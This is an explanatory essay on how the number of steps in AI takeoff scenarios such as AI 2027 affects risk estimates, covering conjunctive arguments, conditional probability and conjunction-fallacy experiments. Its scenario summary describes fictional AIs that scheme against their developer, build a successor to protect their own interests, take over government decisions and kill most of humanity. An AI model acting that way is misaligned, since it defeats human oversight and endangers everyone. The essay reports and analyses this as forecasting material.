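# How many steps lie between today's AI and superintelligence, and what the count does to risk estimates

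## Takeoff scenarios and the dispute over their steps

Superintelligence, or ASI, is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Forecasters disagree about when anyone will build it and whether humanity would survive. They conduct much of this debate through scenarios, which describe a possible future as a sequence of events, sometimes month by month.

Forecasters also work with two lower thresholds. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A system might do this by handling most office work competently, even if it couldn't outthink the best scientists. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no settled definition, but the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses the term for AI that can match or beat leading human experts in almost every kind of mental work.

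Takeoff is the transition from AI near human level to AI far above it, and the term also covers how long that transition takes. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander describes a slow version in which AIs become a little more intelligent, automate a little more of the economy, including chip factories, and use the gains to become a little more intelligent again. Each round has to wait for hardware, construction and regulators, so the process takes decades. In the fast version, the AIs improve software first. They find ways to get more out of existing chips, and the better AIs that result find further ways, without waiting for new factories. Alexander takes the fast version seriously partly because better algorithms account for about half of the scaling of AI since 2020.

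### The story of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is the best-known fast-takeoff scenario. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, from mid-2025 to the end of the decade. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had worked at OpenAI. Alexander rewrote his co-authors' drafts to make them engaging.

The story opens with clumsy AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. They can order a burrito but fail at many other tasks, while more specialised agents start to change the work of programmers. In late 2025 OpenBrain builds the world's largest datacentres and trains Agent-1, which is especially good at helping with AI research. By early 2026 Agent-1 has made the company's algorithmic progress 50% faster. In mid-2026 the Chinese government begins to pool the country's AI research under one company, DeepCent, and by the end of that year the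 market for junior programmers is in turmoil because of AI.

In January 2027, OpenBrain has Agent-2, which it trains continuously and does not release. In February, Chinese spies steal Agent-2's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. In March, thousands of Agent-2 copies help the company make two algorithmic breakthroughs. The resulting system, Agent-3, codes better than any human, and OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it. By June, most of the company's human researchers can no longer contribute anything useful. In September, Agent-4 surpasses every human at AI research. It is also misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from the ones OpenBrain tried to give it, and it secretly works against the company.

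The plot is based on four successive milestones. The last column of the table shows how many times faster OpenBrain's algorithms improve than they would without AI. At 4×, the company makes four weeks of progress in one week.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the race ending | Speed of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best human coder's job in AI research, faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 | 4× |
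| Superhuman AI researcher | The same, for all cognitive tasks in AI research | August 2027 | 25× |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human researcher | November 2027 | 250× |
| Superintelligence | Every cognitive task, much better than the best human | December 2027 | 2,000× |

In October a whistleblower leaks the evidence against Agent-4, and a committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using it. The story splits at this decision. In Kokotajlo and colleagues' race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests. Officials come to depend on Agent-5's advice, robots fill new industrial zones in 2028, and in 2029 the American and Chinese AIs broker a peace deal that puts a joint successor in charge of both countries. In mid-2030 that successor kills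 almost everyone with biological weapons.

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain goes back to a less capable model, brings in outside researchers and switches to a design whose reasoning humans can read. It still builds superintelligence, but this one obeys a small committee of executives and officials, who use their power in ways that are mostly good for the world.

As of December 2026, the early stages of coding automation have arrived. AI writes most of the leading companies' code and does a growing share of their research. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a mid-year revision of the group's forecasts, Kokotajlo put coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers, at about 2. The Automated Coder, an AI that can replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI company, had not yet arrived, and neither had the stages that follow it.

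### What the authors claimed for it

The year in the title of *AI 2027* was the authors' modal year, the single year they thought most likely. This is a weaker claim than the firm prediction that the title suggests and several newspapers reported. A forecaster's median is the date by which they think there is a 50% chance that the event has happened. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the team members' medians for AGI when *AI 2027* was published, including 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Eli Lifland, a co-author with a strong forecasting record.

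The mode and median of a forecast can differ. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the remaining 50% thinly over the following decades. The mode is 2027, but the median is the end of 2029, and the forecaster thinks it 80% likely that AGI will not arrive in 2027.

*AI 2027* also kept its year for a practical reason. Lifland recalled in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an August 2026 AXRP podcast interview, that Kokotajlo's median was about 2027 when the writing began. The median had moved later by publication, but shifting the plot to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting.

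AI 2027 describes its story up to the end of 2026 as much better grounded than the rest, because its authors could mostly extend existing trends for those years. The length of the climb during 2027, from AI that can mostly do a research engineer's job to AI that beats all humans at everything, was roughly their median guess. They thought the climb could plausibly go five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

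They made no such claim for the details. Lifland said the aim was a story as plausible as possible at that level of detail. On large questions, such as whether the AIs would turn out misaligned and how involved governments would get, the team wrote what it thought most likely. It then had to fill in details it knew were improbable. For example, Lifland recalled giving the story's version of the AIs' exact goals a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

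Choosing the likeliest event at every turn would not have produced a realistic story either. Lifland's example is a drastic event with a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who chooses the likeliest outcome month by month will always leave it out, yet the chance of at least one such event over two years is about 52%, if the months are independent. Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies the dangers of advanced AI, made a related complaint in *Thoughts on AI 2027* that the scenario was unrealistically smooth. Wars, tariffs and scandals will interrupt real events, and they can slow AI down more than lucky breaks can speed it up, which is one reason for a median later than the mode. But writing any particular war into the story would have made the story less likely to come true.

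### Two questions

Harms's point depends on the difference between a path, which is one particular sequence of events, and an endpoint, which is an outcome that many sequences could reach. The race and slowdown endings are two paths to superintelligence, but only one of them leads to the death of nearly everyone. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes another path, in which OpenBrain has two strong rivals just one month behind. In the original story, its competitors were three to nine months behind.

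Which stages must happen before superintelligence can exist is a factual question. Many events in a takeoff scenario are not necessary in this sense, and the theft of Agent-2 is probably one of them. Harms doubted that China would use its spies to steal Agent-2 so early, and thought that some other Chinese move would provoke much the same American reaction.

One of the March breakthroughs looks more important. It lets Agent-3 reason in streams of numbers, called "neuralese", instead of written words. But Kokotajlo and colleagues offered substitutes that would serve the plot as well, such as models that think in an efficient artificial language humans find hard to read.

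Automated research, which drives the whole scenario, is a harder case. To date each milestone after the superhuman coder, AI 2027 first estimates how long human researchers would need to reach it on their own, then shortens that time to account for AI's help. This method assumes that humans would eventually reach each milestone without automation, so automation affects only the date.

The answer can also depend on whether the endpoint is superintelligence or catastrophe. AI 2027 acknowledges that if the first AIs to automate research still reason in mostly honest English, developers will notice misalignment far more easily and the story becomes more hopeful. That would make catastrophe less likely, but it would not prevent superintelligence, which still arrives in the slowdown ending, where humans can read the AI's reasoning.

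The other question is about reasoning: what does a longer list of stages do to a probability? The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, a critique from 2025, gave the bluntest answer. Marcus saw the story as a stack of long shots, among them reliable agents, neuralese, a series of specific political choices, machines with hostile motives and humans who give in without a fight. For illustration, Marcus supposed eight such conditions, gave each a 5% chance, which he considered generous, and treated them as independent. The chance that all eight come true is then

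0.05⁸ ≈ 3.9 × 10⁻¹¹,

or about one in 26 billion. Marcus concluded that the story's ending had a probability indistinguishable from zero.

This is a conjunctive argument, meaning that its conclusion holds only if several conditions are all met. A disjunctive argument needs only one of its conditions to be met. According to *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, on the discussion site Effective Altruism Forum, a disaster that requires every condition can be no more probable than the least probable of them. If any one condition is enough, the disaster is at least as probable as the most probable of them. Real cases usually mix the two. For example, a disaster might follow either from A and B together or from C alone.

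Defenders of the scenario answer Marcus by arguing that some of the steps he treats as necessary have alternatives. Lifland told AXRP that once everyone defers to misaligned AIs that run everything, the bad outcome is overdetermined, and the bioweapon is just the mechanism the authors picked. The authors also say the plot would still work if Agent-5, which has superhuman charm in the scenario, were no better at politics than an ordinary corporate lobbyist.

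The reply is a good objection to a calculation that counts the bioweapon as a separate step. But Lifland's claim assumes that the AIs are already misaligned and in charge, and the calculation must still include those two conditions however many weapons the AIs could choose from.

The critic and the defender can both be right, which makes it easy for them to misunderstand each other. The exact story is very improbable, as the critic says and the authors agree, but the endpoint can still occur if many of the details turn out wrong. By mid-2026 one whole stage had already failed to appear, as the AI Futures forecasters saw no sign that Beijing had merged its AI projects. The exact story was therefore false, yet in the same update the forecasters moved their forecasts for later milestones slightly earlier.

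Critics may be tempted to treat a scenario's tiny probability as the probability of superintelligence itself, which is a mistake unless they show that the listed steps are necessary. Defenders may show that a detail is replaceable and wrongly conclude that the outcome is likely, which does not follow unless the replacements are themselves probable.

Marcus objects that AI 2027 never explains how anyone would get from Agent-1 to Agent-2 or Agent-3. This is a factual objection, and it doesn't depend on multiplying the probabilities of the steps. If current methods cannot produce reliable agents, a step that may well be necessary is missing. Marcus also notes that a late breakthrough would delay everything after it, perhaps by decades, while the scenario would fail if the breakthrough never came. Such a delay would make a forecast for 2027 wrong but leave open whether superintelligence arrives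 in 2040. Marcus thought AGI within three years was very unlikely, but he would not promise that it was more than ten years away.

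## What probability theory says about adding steps

The probability that two events both happen is never higher than the probability of either one. Marcus's calculation starts from this uncontroversial fact, called the conjunction rule. Every possible future that contains both A and B also contains A, so P(A and B) cannot exceed P(A), however the events influence each other. A scenario is a conjunction of all its events, so each detail a writer adds lowers the scenario's probability, or leaves it unchanged if the rest of the story already made the detail certain.

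The chain rule gives the size of the drop. For three events,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B).

The vertical bar means "given", so P(B|A) is the conditional probability of B in a future where A has happened. The last factor is the probability of C in a future where both A and B have happened. A fourth event would add a fourth factor, the probability of that event given the first three.

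If a forecaster gives a 0.6 chance that AI automates coding by a certain date, and a 0.5 chance that it then automates the rest of AI research, the story in which both happen has a probability of 0.30. Adding congressional hearings, which have a 0.9 chance in such a future, lowers the probability only to 0.27. Adding a war with a 0.02 chance instead would lower it to 0.006. The number of events is therefore a poor guide to a story's probability, since one event with a 0.02 chance lowers it more than thirty events with a 0.9 chance each.

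Marcus assumes the conditions are independent, so learning that seven of them had come true would leave the probability of the eighth at 0.05. The chain rule does not require independence.

### Necessary and optional steps

An endpoint's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the paths that reach it, as long as the paths are specific enough that no two can both happen. Adding detail splits a path into several less probable ones without changing the endpoint's probability. For example, if a path that includes the theft of an AI model has a probability of 0.10, splitting it by the date of the theft might give three paths with probabilities of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05, which still add up to 0.10.

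A step S is necessary for an endpoint E if E cannot happen without it, or P(E|not S) = 0. The general formula, known as the law of total probability, covers both cases:

P(E) = P(E|S) P(S) + P(E|not S) P(not S).

If a step is necessary, the last term is zero, so the endpoint can be no more probable than the step. If the step is optional, the last term may be the larger one. Suppose the theft has a 0.3 chance of happening, and the endpoint has a 0.6 chance with the theft and a 0.5 chance without it. The endpoint's probability is then (0.3 × 0.6) + (0.7 × 0.5) = 0.18 + 0.35 = 0.53. A forecaster who treats the theft as necessary drops the last term and reports 0.18, about a third of the correct figure.

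When the steps form a story that ends in E, the product of their probabilities is a minimum for P(E), because other stories may end there too. If the steps are instead necessary conditions for E, the product is a maximum, because all of them might hold without E happening. The product equals P(E) only if every step is necessary and the steps together are enough for E.

If Marcus's one in 26 billion is the probability of one particular story, the probability of the endpoint is at least that high and could be anything higher. The figure would be a maximum only if the endpoint required every condition on the list, and it probably doesn't require the specific political choices.

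A forecaster can often fix such a list by describing a step more broadly. According to the scenario, the step "Agent-3 reasons in neuralese" has substitutes. "The leading AI reasons in a form that humans cannot easily read" includes those substitutes, so it is a better candidate for a necessary step in a story where misalignment goes unnoticed.

### Adding up the routes

A shorter route to an endpoint can be less probable than a longer one if its steps are harder. For example, an endpoint might have two independent routes. One has six steps, each with a 0.8 chance given the steps before it, so the whole route has a probability of 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26. The other has two steps, with chances of 0.4 and 0.5, so its probability is 0.20.

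Adding 0.26 and 0.20 gives 0.46, which is too high. It counts twice the futures in which both routes would work. The correct formula for a union, the event that at least one of two things happens, subtracts the overlap:

P(R or Q) = P(R) + P(Q) − P(R and Q).

If the routes are independent, the overlap is 0.26 × 0.20 ≈ 0.05, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.26 + 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.41. With many independent routes, it is easier to multiply the chances of failure and subtract the result from one, which here gives 1 − (0.74 × 0.80) ≈ 0.41. Leaving out the two-step route would cut the estimate by more than a third.

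Adding the probabilities of different routes to a catastrophe works well when the routes are rare or cannot both happen, but it can badly overstate the risk when many routes overlap. If ten routes each have a probability of 0.2, their sum is 2, which is impossible for a probability. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89. But they may all depend on the same condition, that powerful AIs have hostile goals. Suppose this condition has a probability of 0.25 and, once it holds, each route works independently with probability 0.8. Each route still has an overall probability of 0.2, but the chance of catastrophe is just under 0.25, because extra routes cannot raise it above the probability of the condition they share.

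### Dependence between steps

Shared causes also affect the steps within a single route. A well-known example is the trial of Sally Clark, a British mother accused of killing her two infant sons. An expert witness took a published rate of sudden infant death for similar families, about 1 in 8,500, and squared it to get 1 in 73 million for two such deaths. The Royal Statistical Society (2001) objected that this is, in general, statistically invalid. Squaring the rate would be right only if the deaths were independent, but children in one family share genes and a home, so a first death is evidence that something in the family raises the risk of a second.

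In forecasts the shared cause is often a fact about the world that nobody knows yet, such as how far current training methods can go. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that the world is favourable to a five-step route, so that each step has a 0.95 chance. Otherwise each step has a 0.3 chance. Within either kind of world the steps are independent. A forecaster who considers any one step in isolation should give it

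0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.495.

Multiplying five of these gives 0.495⁵ ≈ 0.03. The true probability is the average over the two kinds of world:

0.3 × 0.95⁵ + 0.7 × 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.23,

nearly eight times as much. The chain rule gives the same 0.23 if the forecaster updates after each step, because every success makes it more likely that the world is favourable.

| Step | Chance that the world is favourable, before this step | Chance of this step, given the earlier ones | Chance of getting this far |
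|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.495 | 0.495 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.23 |

Most of the doubt falls on the first two steps. A forecaster who still uses 0.495 for the fifth step is ignoring the evidence from the first four. The error grows with the number of steps. For ten such steps, the naive product is below 0.1%, while the true figure is about 18%.

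Dependence can also make the naive product too high. An early success can provoke a reaction that makes the later steps less probable than they looked in isolation, as when a frightening AI system leads governments to restrict the next one. A forecaster has to decide which effect is larger in each case.

### How sensitive the answer is to the number of steps

Even when a forecaster conditions properly, small errors accumulate over a long list of steps. The next table shows the probability of a whole route when every step has the same probability, given that the earlier steps have happened.

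| Chance of each step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 24 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.005 |
| 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| 0.996 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.91 |

Multiplying the probabilities of 24 steps at 0.95 each gives an overall probability of 0.29. For the overall probability to reach 0.9, each step needs a probability of about 0.996. Few people can tell by introspection whether their confidence in a step is 0.95 or 0.996, but over 24 steps that difference separates an unlikely outcome from a very likely one.

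This matters most when the forecaster chooses how finely to divide the route. An outcome with a true probability of 0.9 has that probability whether it is described in one step or in 24, so the probabilities assigned to individual steps must rise as the list gets longer. A forecaster who considers anything above 0.95 overconfident cannot raise them far enough, and the final estimate then depends mainly on the number of steps. The article *multiple stage fallacy* lists such middling probabilities as one of three faults, along with using unconditional probabilities and neglecting alternative routes.

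The same multiplication can make a catastrophe look likely. Harms imagines a forecaster who divides humanity's survival alongside superintelligence into a hundred yearly stages. The forecaster knows little about a remote year such as 2093 and gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving it. Using that figure for every year gives 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, and so a 63% chance that superintelligence kills everyone within the century. But anyone who reaches 2093 has already lived with superintelligence for decades, which is strong evidence that it is safe. Harms argues that a forecaster can call a figure conditional on the earlier stages without having imagined the world in which those stages happened.

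A long chain of steps can still make an outcome unlikely. If 24 steps are all necessary and each has a 0.95 chance given that the earlier ones have happened, the outcome has at most about a 29% chance.

### Trusting a source that keeps being right

Unlike the forecaster in the example with two kinds of world, real forecasters don't know exactly how much to learn from each success. One formal argument about what they should do comes from work on logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that no one has yet proved or refuted.

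*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true, so a price of 70 cents corresponds to a probability of 0.7. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The paper proves that a computer program can meet this standard.

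The argument relies on two theorems about such a reasoner. The first, provability induction, applies when an efficient program generates an endless list of provable statements. The probability that the reasoner assigns to the nth statement on day n then approaches 1 as n grows, even if the proof would take far longer than n days to find. Otherwise a trader could keep buying the statements at a discount and profit indefinitely as they were proved. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the reasoner to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checks enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims to start trusting those he cannot yet check.

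The second theorem, closure under conditioning, implies that a logical inductor remains one when it assumes additional statements and revises its probabilities accordingly.

Now let an efficient program produce statements s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on, all consistent with one another and with the reasoner's axioms. Let the reasoner assume them one by one. Relative to the enlarged set of axioms, every statement on the list is trivially provable, including those the reasoner has not reached yet. Provability induction therefore applies to the next statement in line:

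Pₙ(sₙ₊₁ | s₁ and s₂ and … and sₙ) → 1 as n grows,

where Pₙ is the reasoner's probability on day n. The reasoner may have found every statement improbable at the outset and may have no idea how the program works. A long enough run of successes still earns the program trust. By analogy, someone who doubted each stage of a takeoff scenario should, on imagining that the first several stages came true, give more credit to the way of thinking that predicted them, and should not return to the original doubts for the next stage.

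The analogy supports the direction of this adjustment but not its size. Garrabrant and colleagues set no limit on how long convergence takes and warn that it may take a very long time. MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper* (2016), calls the algorithm theoretical rather than practical. A takeoff scenario has perhaps five or ten major stages. Two programs can agree on their first ten statements and contradict each other on the eleventh. The theorem applies to both lists, so the reasoner cannot tell from ten successes alone which program to trust.

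*Logical Induction* also shows that a conjunction's probability need not approach zero as the conjunction gets longer. Standard set theory has infinitely many axioms. If a reasoner gave each one independent 50:50 odds, the probability that all are true would be zero. A logical inductor gives them a positive joint probability if they are consistent. By the chain rule, the joint probability is the product of each axiom's probability given the earlier ones, and these factors can approach 1 fast enough to keep the product above zero. For example, the infinite product 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × … equals 1/2, even though every factor is below 1.

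### Three meanings of complexity

"Complex" can refer to the number of events in a story, the number of free parameters in a model, or the complexity of the underlying hypothesis. Any of these can increase without the others, and the conjunction rule applies directly only to the number of events. Occam's razor, the principle that simpler theories are preferable, therefore doesn't necessarily favor a scenario with fewer stages.

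Free parameters are the quantities a modeller can adjust to fit the data. A simple growth model with two of them, a starting level and a growth rate, predicts 120 events, one figure for each month of a decade. A model with thirty parameters might make a single prediction, that superintelligence arrives by 2035.

Adding a parameter widens a claim, whereas adding an event narrows it. Every straight line is also a quadratic curve whose squared term is zero, so "the trend is a line" cannot be more probable than "the trend is a line or some other quadratic". According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys proposed in 1921 giving simpler equations higher probabilities before seeing the evidence, and Karl Popper later objected that simpler theories are often less probable than complex ones.

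The main argument against extra parameters is that a flexible model can fit accidents in the existing data and then predict new data badly. The statistician Hirotugu Akaike worked out a correction for this in 1973. In the usual form of the correction, the modeller takes the logarithm of the probability that the best-fitting version of the model gives to the data, and subtracts one for each parameter. The result estimates how well the model will predict, not the probability that it is true, and includes no penalty for the number of events the model predicts.

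The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* distinguishes elegance (the number and conciseness of a theory's basic principles) from parsimony (the number of kinds of things it postulates). The two often conflict. Astronomers who postulated Neptune had to assume an unseen planet, but they could then explain the irregular orbits of other planets without complicating the laws of motion.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts a "razor of silence", which prefers A to "A and B", with a "razor of denial", which prefers "A and not B" to "A and B". The conjunction rule supports the first razor but not the second. A takeoff story that doesn't mention spies is at least as probable as the same story with a theft by spies. But if a theft has a 0.7 chance given the rest of the story, the version with a theft is more than twice as probable as the version in which the company's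 security holds.

A story with many events can also express a simple hypothesis. In the five-step example, one fact about the world made all five successes likely. Scientists often infer a single common cause when events occur together, although the encyclopedia notes that this inference usually depends on empirical assumptions. *Logical Induction* gives a precise version of the idea that simplicity is a property of descriptions. A logical inductor's eventual probability for any statement that its axioms do not refute is at least C × 2⁻ᵏ, where C is a fixed positive number and k is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the statement. A short program can print "All of the next million tosses land heads", while a patternless list of only a thousand results needs a much longer one.

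### When the calculation itself may be wrong

All these formulas take the forecaster's list of steps and their dependencies as correct. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, add the possibility that the argument behind an estimate is flawed. Let X be a catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

A risk assessment gives only P(X|A), but P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A). Neither term in the sum can be negative, so P(X) is at least P(X|not A)P(not A), however small P(X|A) is.

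In the paper's example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report's argument has a one in a thousand chance of being seriously flawed, and if it is, the chance of the catastrophe is one in a thousand. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. The assumed chance of a flaw is modest. The paper cites an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would end in retraction if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones do.

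Long arguments are especially likely to contain an error. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, began work, physicists calculated the risk that it would create a form of matter able to consume the Earth. They used an argument of about 30 steps and put the probability below 2 in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues point out that if each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far higher than the estimated risk. The argument did have a gap, which two researchers noticed only after the collider had run for five years. It took the Earth's survival as evidence of safety without allowing for the fact that nobody would be here to observe the Earth if it had been destroyed. Their corrected bound was even lower, under one in a trillion per year, so a flawed argument can have a true conclusion.

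Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, doubt about an argument could just as well lower a probability as raise it, but when the original estimate is extremely low, almost any alternative is higher. By the same reasoning, doubt lowers extremely high estimates. Independent arguments for the same conclusion reduce the effect, because they would all have to fail.

To apply the formula to Marcus's eight conditions, let X be the scenario's deadly endpoint, reached by any path. Suppose there is only a 1% chance that the calculation fails, because the conditions are correlated or some are unnecessary, and a 5% chance of the endpoint if it does. The probability of X is then at least 0.01 × 0.05, or one in 2,000, which is about 13 million times Marcus's product. The 5% is hard to justify because it stands for P(X|not A), which Ord and colleagues regard as the hardest term to estimate.

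A small chance of error matters little for less extreme estimates, but arguments about AI may deserve much more than a 1% chance of error. If an argument has a 30% chance of being unsound, and the chance of catastrophe is 20% when it is unsound, an estimate of 2% rises to about 7% and an estimate of 95% falls to about 73%.

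## Experiments on how people judge multi-step events

Adding an event to a story can never make it more probable, but it often makes it more convincing. To demonstrate this, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman invented a woman named Linda in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. As a philosophy student, she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and she joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. The psychologists asked 142 undergraduates which was more probable, "Linda is a bank teller" or "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement".

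Eighty-five percent chose the second statement, which cannot be the more probable one because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The conjunction fallacy is judging a combination of events more probable than one of the events alone. Gary Marcus invokes the Linda problem in his critique of *AI 2027*.

Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people judge how well a statement fits the description and give that as its probability. Linda sounds like a feminist and nothing like a bank teller, so adding that she is a feminist improves the fit. When the researchers left out the description and called her only a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone followed the conjunction rule.

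### Adding a cause to a forecast

A second group of experiments comes closer to a takeoff scenario because it involves chains of causes. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely break off diplomatic relations in 1983. The others estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and such a break. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for both events.

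The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break. Students made the same error about a flood. Half of 245 undergraduates estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, and their average was 2.2%. The other half estimated the chance of an earthquake in California causing a flood that deadly, and their average was 3.1%.

Each forecaster in Istanbul saw only one version, so none of them contradicted themselves. Respondents picked from nine fixed answers, including 0.1% and 0.5%, so although one group's average was about triple the other's, the two were less than one step apart on the scale. The experiment also doesn't show which group was wrong. The second group may have been too impressed by a good story, or the first may have failed to think of any way a break could happen. Neither event occurred in 1983, which was the likely outcome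 under either estimate.

Another pair of questions isolates the effect of the causal link. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 undergraduates about a health survey of adult men that included a Mr. F., and asked whether it was more probable that Mr. F. had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. Of these students, 58% chose the second option. For a different group of 90, the age belonged to an unrelated man, and only 29% chose the second option, which now read "Mr. F. has had a heart attack and Mr. G. is over 55".

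A cause can have this effect even when it isn't obvious. In a problem about a businessman under police investigation, 23% of students thought it more likely that he had killed an employee than that he was a drug addict. When the statement included a motive, to stop the employee talking to the police, the figure was 50%. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive does most to make an act seem likely when it explains the act, seems fairly likely in itself and would not have come to mind unprompted. The stolen model in *AI 2027* arguably meets all of these conditions. It gives the American government a reason to step in, and many readers would not have thought of it themselves.

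### Did participants misread the question?

Tversky and Kahneman anticipated the usual objection to the Linda problem and tried several versions of the problem. The objection is that people read "Linda is a bank teller" as "Linda is a bank teller and not a feminist", which would make it sensible to judge the other statement more likely.

| Version | Participants | Share who favoured the feminist bank teller |
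|---|---|---|
| Choose the more probable statement | 142 undergraduates | 85% |
| Rate each statement from 1 to 9 | 119 undergraduates | 82% |
| Rate each, with the first reading "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 undergraduates | 57% |
| Choose which statement to bet on for $10 | 60 undergraduates | 56% |
| Rate each statement from 1 to 9 | 64 graduate students who had taken statistics courses | 36% |

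Participants who rate the statements separately have little reason to treat them as alternatives, yet separate ratings barely changed the result. Adding an explicit "whether or not" while keeping the same scale cut the error rate from 82% to 57%. Misreading may therefore explain some of the original result, but more than half of the participants still made the error when the wording ruled out that misreading.

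The objection is weaker outside the Linda problem. Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 hospital doctors short case histories, such as that of a woman with a blood clot in the lung, and asked them to rank possible symptoms by likelihood. On average, 91% ranked the combination of an unlikely symptom and a typical one above the unlikely symptom alone. The instructions told the doctors that a patient could have several of the symptoms. The researchers later asked 62 of the doctors how they had understood a single listed symptom, and 60 said they had assumed the patient might have others too.

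Another experiment avoided the word "probable". Students could win $25 if a sequence they chose turned up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red, green, red, red, red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start. The longer one looks more typical of a mostly green die, but it can't appear without the shorter one. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% bet on the longer sequence.

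The forecasters in Istanbul had even less reason to misread their question. Those who judged the diplomatic break alone never saw the version with an invasion, so nothing prompted them to take the question to mean a break without one.

Most of these repetitions come from the same two researchers, who designed their problems to provoke errors and warned that the results don't measure how common the errors are in everyday life. Other psychologists, including Robert Wyer and Ruth Beyth-Marom, had also reported estimates that broke the conjunction rule.

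Tversky and Kahneman also conceded that detail can be useful. If someone asks what Linda is doing these days, "a feminist bank teller" may be a better answer than "a bank teller" because it is more informative and only somewhat less likely to be true. Similarly, a forecast of 6% to 9% inflation can be more useful than a forecast of 3% to 12%, even though the wider range is more likely to be right. A detailed AI scenario may be useful to a planner for the same reason, but that is not evidence that the scenario is likely.

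### Chains of events and alternative causes

People misjudge the probability of compound events even in simple gambles. Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, offered participants a choice between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a compound of several such events. Their estimates of the compound's probability were biased towards the probability of its components, so they overestimated conjunctions, where every event has to happen, and underestimated disjunctions, where at least one has to happen.

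Suppose 90% of the marbles in a bag are red, and a player draws seven times, putting the marble back after each draw. The chance that all seven are red is 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48, slightly worse than a coin toss, but a player who is thinking of the 0.9 will prefer to bet on the marbles. If only 10% are red, the chance of at least one red marble in seven draws is 1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.52, slightly better than a coin toss, but the bet will look bad to a player who is thinking of the 0.1.

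By analogy, readers are likely to overrate a long plot in which each step seems natural, and to underrate an outcome with many separate causes that are each improbable. Tversky and Kahneman warned that people who judge probabilities by imagining scenarios tend to think a plan is more likely to succeed than fail, even when the two are equally likely, because it can fail in many unlikely ways. This bias could make a smooth path to superintelligence in 2027 look too likely, since many small obstacles could each delay it, and could make catastrophe look too unlikely if it has many independent causes.

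### Unpacking an event

The description of an event can change its judged probability even if the event stays the same. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach a degree of support, s, to each description. If A is the hypothesis under consideration and B is the alternative, the judged probability of A is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Unpacking a description means naming particular cases it covers. "A catastrophe caused by AI" might become "a catastrophe caused by an AI-designed pathogen, by AI-controlled weapons or by AI in some other way". Both descriptions cover the same futures, but the named cases bring to mind reasons that the general phrase does not.

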